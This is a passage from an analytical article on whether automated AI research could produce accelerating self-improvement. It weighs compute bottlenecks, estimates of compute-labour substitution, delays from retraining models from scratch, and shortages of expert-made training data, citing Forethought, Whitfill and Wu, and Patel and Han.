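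The same measurements partly support Greenblatt. The transformer is already ahead, and its lead is growing, in runs that would cost less than ten cents each on an H100. Small experiments can therefore identify an advance of this kind even if they predict its size badly. Gundlach and colleagues think some algorithms may do worse than existing ones at small scale and overtake them only in large runs. Such algorithms would be much harder to find.

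### Whether researchers can replace compute

If small tests aren't enough, AI researchers may run out of compute for experiments long before they run out of ideas. Economists study this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

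When σ is above 1, compute and research labour are substitutes, so more researchers can make up for a lack of compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and additional researchers soon have too little compute to test their ideas. When σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs buses and drivers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. They combined headcounts, wages and chip rental prices with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. They got a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

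They then replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If a run at a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and labour appear to be strong complements.

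The estimate flips because FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute and labour were complements, cheaper compute would have left a larger share for staff.

The largest training runs grew faster than FLOP prices fell. If the price of a FLOP halves while the largest runs grow eightfold, an experiment at a thousandth of their size costs four times as much as before. Even as these experiments became more expensive, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that staff couldn't replace the experiments.

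The choice between the two models has a large effect on future steps. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort, which with equal weights is:

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Suppose AI systems give a developer 100 times as much research labour, while its compute for experiments stays the same. If each step takes a fixed amount of research effort, and experiments for a step used to take 3% of training compute, the results are:

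| σ | Research effort | Experiment compute per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much | 0.09% |
| 1 (between substitutes and complements) | 10 times as much | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | Twice as much | 1.5% |
| 0 | No change | 3% |

These figures leave out the compute needed to run the AI researchers, and they assume that ideas don't get harder to find.

The models also differ on what happens to f when the reference model grows. f falls if experiments can stay the same size, as in the earlier example of growing training runs, but stays at 3% if experiments have to grow with the frontier. In the second case, a tenfold rise in training compute also raises the step's compute tenfold, and f doesn't show this increase.

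Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate for experiments therefore gives no independent information on how many experiments the companies ran. When they calculated compute prices differently in one robustness test, the estimate for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That changes the result from substitutes to just within the range for complements, although Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar.

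One reason to prefer the version with experiments is that accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't happen if only raw compute mattered. But if both versions leave out something important, adding this variable could make the estimate worse.

A developer may also be able to avoid the bottleneck by no longer making its models larger and instead using better algorithms to train equally capable ones with less compute. Each experiment would then need less compute too. AI researchers might also get better at extrapolating from small runs, which would raise x. Whitfill and Wu assume that x stays constant, a point on which Josephson and Greenblatt disagree.

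### Retraining and the calendar

A step's compute doesn't show how long the step takes. If the chips run at the same utilisation:

days for the step = f × days for the reference run × (chips in that run ÷ chips for the step)

A step that uses 3% of the compute of a 100-day training run takes three days on all of the run's chips and 300 days on a hundredth of them. Some improvements save time without reducing the FLOP used. FlashAttention had a G of 1.00 in Sanderson and colleagues' larger model because it leaves the arithmetic almost unchanged, but it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320.

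The longest delay comes from training a new model from scratch, which improvements such as a new architecture require. When Tom Davidson examined this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), training a leading model took about three months, and developers released new ones every one to two years.

Suppose research for a new model takes 300 days and training takes 100. Even if AI systems could do the research instantly, each generation would still take 100 days, so progress would be only four times as fast. For progress to keep accelerating, training runs have to get shorter as well.

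Better algorithms can shorten training runs. If training efficiency doubles, a developer can train a model with twice the effective compute in the same time, or an equally capable model in half the time. Davidson estimates that, if retraining is ignored, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, although the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. When retraining is included, the developer has to use one more doubling to halve the length of the training run. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

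The delay from retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. If the pace would double after one doubling of efficiency without retraining, it takes two doublings with retraining.

Davidson also simulated the process in a spreadsheet. He began with an AI system that can fully automate AI research and assumed software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one version, half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuous retraining. In the other, there is no retraining, all the compute goes to research, and every improvement takes effect at once. He measured the months until efficiency becomes infinite in the model, which can't happen in reality but gives both versions the same finishing point.

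| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, 30-day initial run | With retraining, 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process about three times as long if the initial run takes 100 days and about twice as long if it takes 30. Part of this slowdown occurs because the version with retraining has only half as much compute for research.

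These delays are much longer than the 20% estimate because the simulation begins with rapid research and a long training run. That estimate assumes that developers have already shortened their runs gradually as research sped up. Davidson therefore expects retraining to matter most if AI systems suddenly become able to automate research.

Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods. The analysis assumes that developers can divide training among enough chips to finish it quickly. If they can't, the delay could be much longer. But the analysis also leaves out improvements that don't require a new model, such as better scaffolds, fine-tuning and cheaper inference. These could allow fast progress between training runs, although most of the scaffold gains measured so far were narrow.

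### Data that takes people instead of FLOP

Some improvements depend on data that people have to make. Developers pay experts to write detailed solutions or to record how they work. They also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks, such as building software, with a way to grade the result. Making this data can cost a lot of money while using almost no compute.

Suppose experts write 10,000 solutions of 10,000 tokens each, and each solution takes five hours at $100 an hour. The data costs $5 million and takes the equivalent of 25 people working for a year. Training the earlier hypothetical model, with 100 billion active parameters, on these 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $135 of chip time. The whole step uses 0.0002% as many FLOP as pre-training but costs about 7% as much money.

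AI systems could write the solutions instead, so the resource used would again be compute. Even if the model generated 1,000 tokens for every one it kept, writing them would take only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.07% of pre-training compute. The compute needed to write the data is therefore a much smaller obstacle than making the data good enough to teach the model something new.

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, compared with tens of billions on compute. It also cites guesses that generating data takes about 20% of the companies' compute. If these figures are right, counting only FLOP leaves out a substantial minority of the cost.

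Data may have contributed more to recent progress than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text datasets from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, better data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better methods brought a 3.7-fold gain. Together they brought a gain of about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

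These results come from small models and easy benchmarks. Patel and Han think careful selection of data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text. They also think better methods may be valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible.

Most of the measured data gains came from selecting better text from the internet, not from paying experts. Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could test different selections by training small models on them. So this kind of progress could speed up along with AI research, as long as there is still better text to select.

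### Does a shortage of data stop acceleration?

Forethought argues that data will slow self-improvement but won't stop it from accelerating. It doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a serious limit, because better software can achieve the same capabilities with less data as well as less compute. It is more concerned about two other problems.

The ratio leaves out data quality. Developers now improve data largely by drawing on what human experts know. Once AI systems surpass those experts, they will have to construct better examples than any that people have made. Forethought thinks this is possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but expects slower progress.

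New techniques also come without a body of writing about them. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If an AI system invents a replacement, its successors will have only the few documents it has written. Current models need many more examples than people do, so they may be worse at using their own inventions than at using human ones. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

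Forethought still expects acceleration because these handicaps should be about the same at every stage. If successive steps would otherwise take 100, 80 and 64 days, a handicap that lengthens each by 50% makes them take 150, 120 and 96 days, so each step still takes 20% less time than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if the data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

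The conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. In this example, if the factor by which it lengthens each step grew by more than 25% from one step to the next, each step would take longer than the last and progress would slow. Forethought gives plausible reasons to expect a constant handicap but no measurements.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the opposing case in Transformer. He argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, such as choosing good experiments and running huge computing clusters, and that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC recorded and narrated their work, he thinks developers would need months of recordings, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. He expects many such delays to add several years.

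Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds reinforcement learning environments for leading developers, also sees a shortage of expertise. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems but can hire only a limited number. He warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who co-wrote the study of pre-training data, suspects that models will need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field.

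Forethought answers that AI systems will invent methods that learn from as few examples as people do. It notes that a trained chess program can't play Go, but that the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. So a method developed on digital tasks could also work outside them. Humans show that such efficient learning is possible, but not that AI systems that learn inefficiently can discover how to do it.

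The two sides disagree less about the near future. Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, the stage where Reed's and McIntyre's evidence is most relevant. Its claim about acceleration concerns the period afterwards, when AI systems can diagnose their own research failures and create training data to correct them. Developers could start measuring the paradigm tax now by comparing how well a model uses established techniques with how well it uses equally difficult ones that AI systems have only recently invented.
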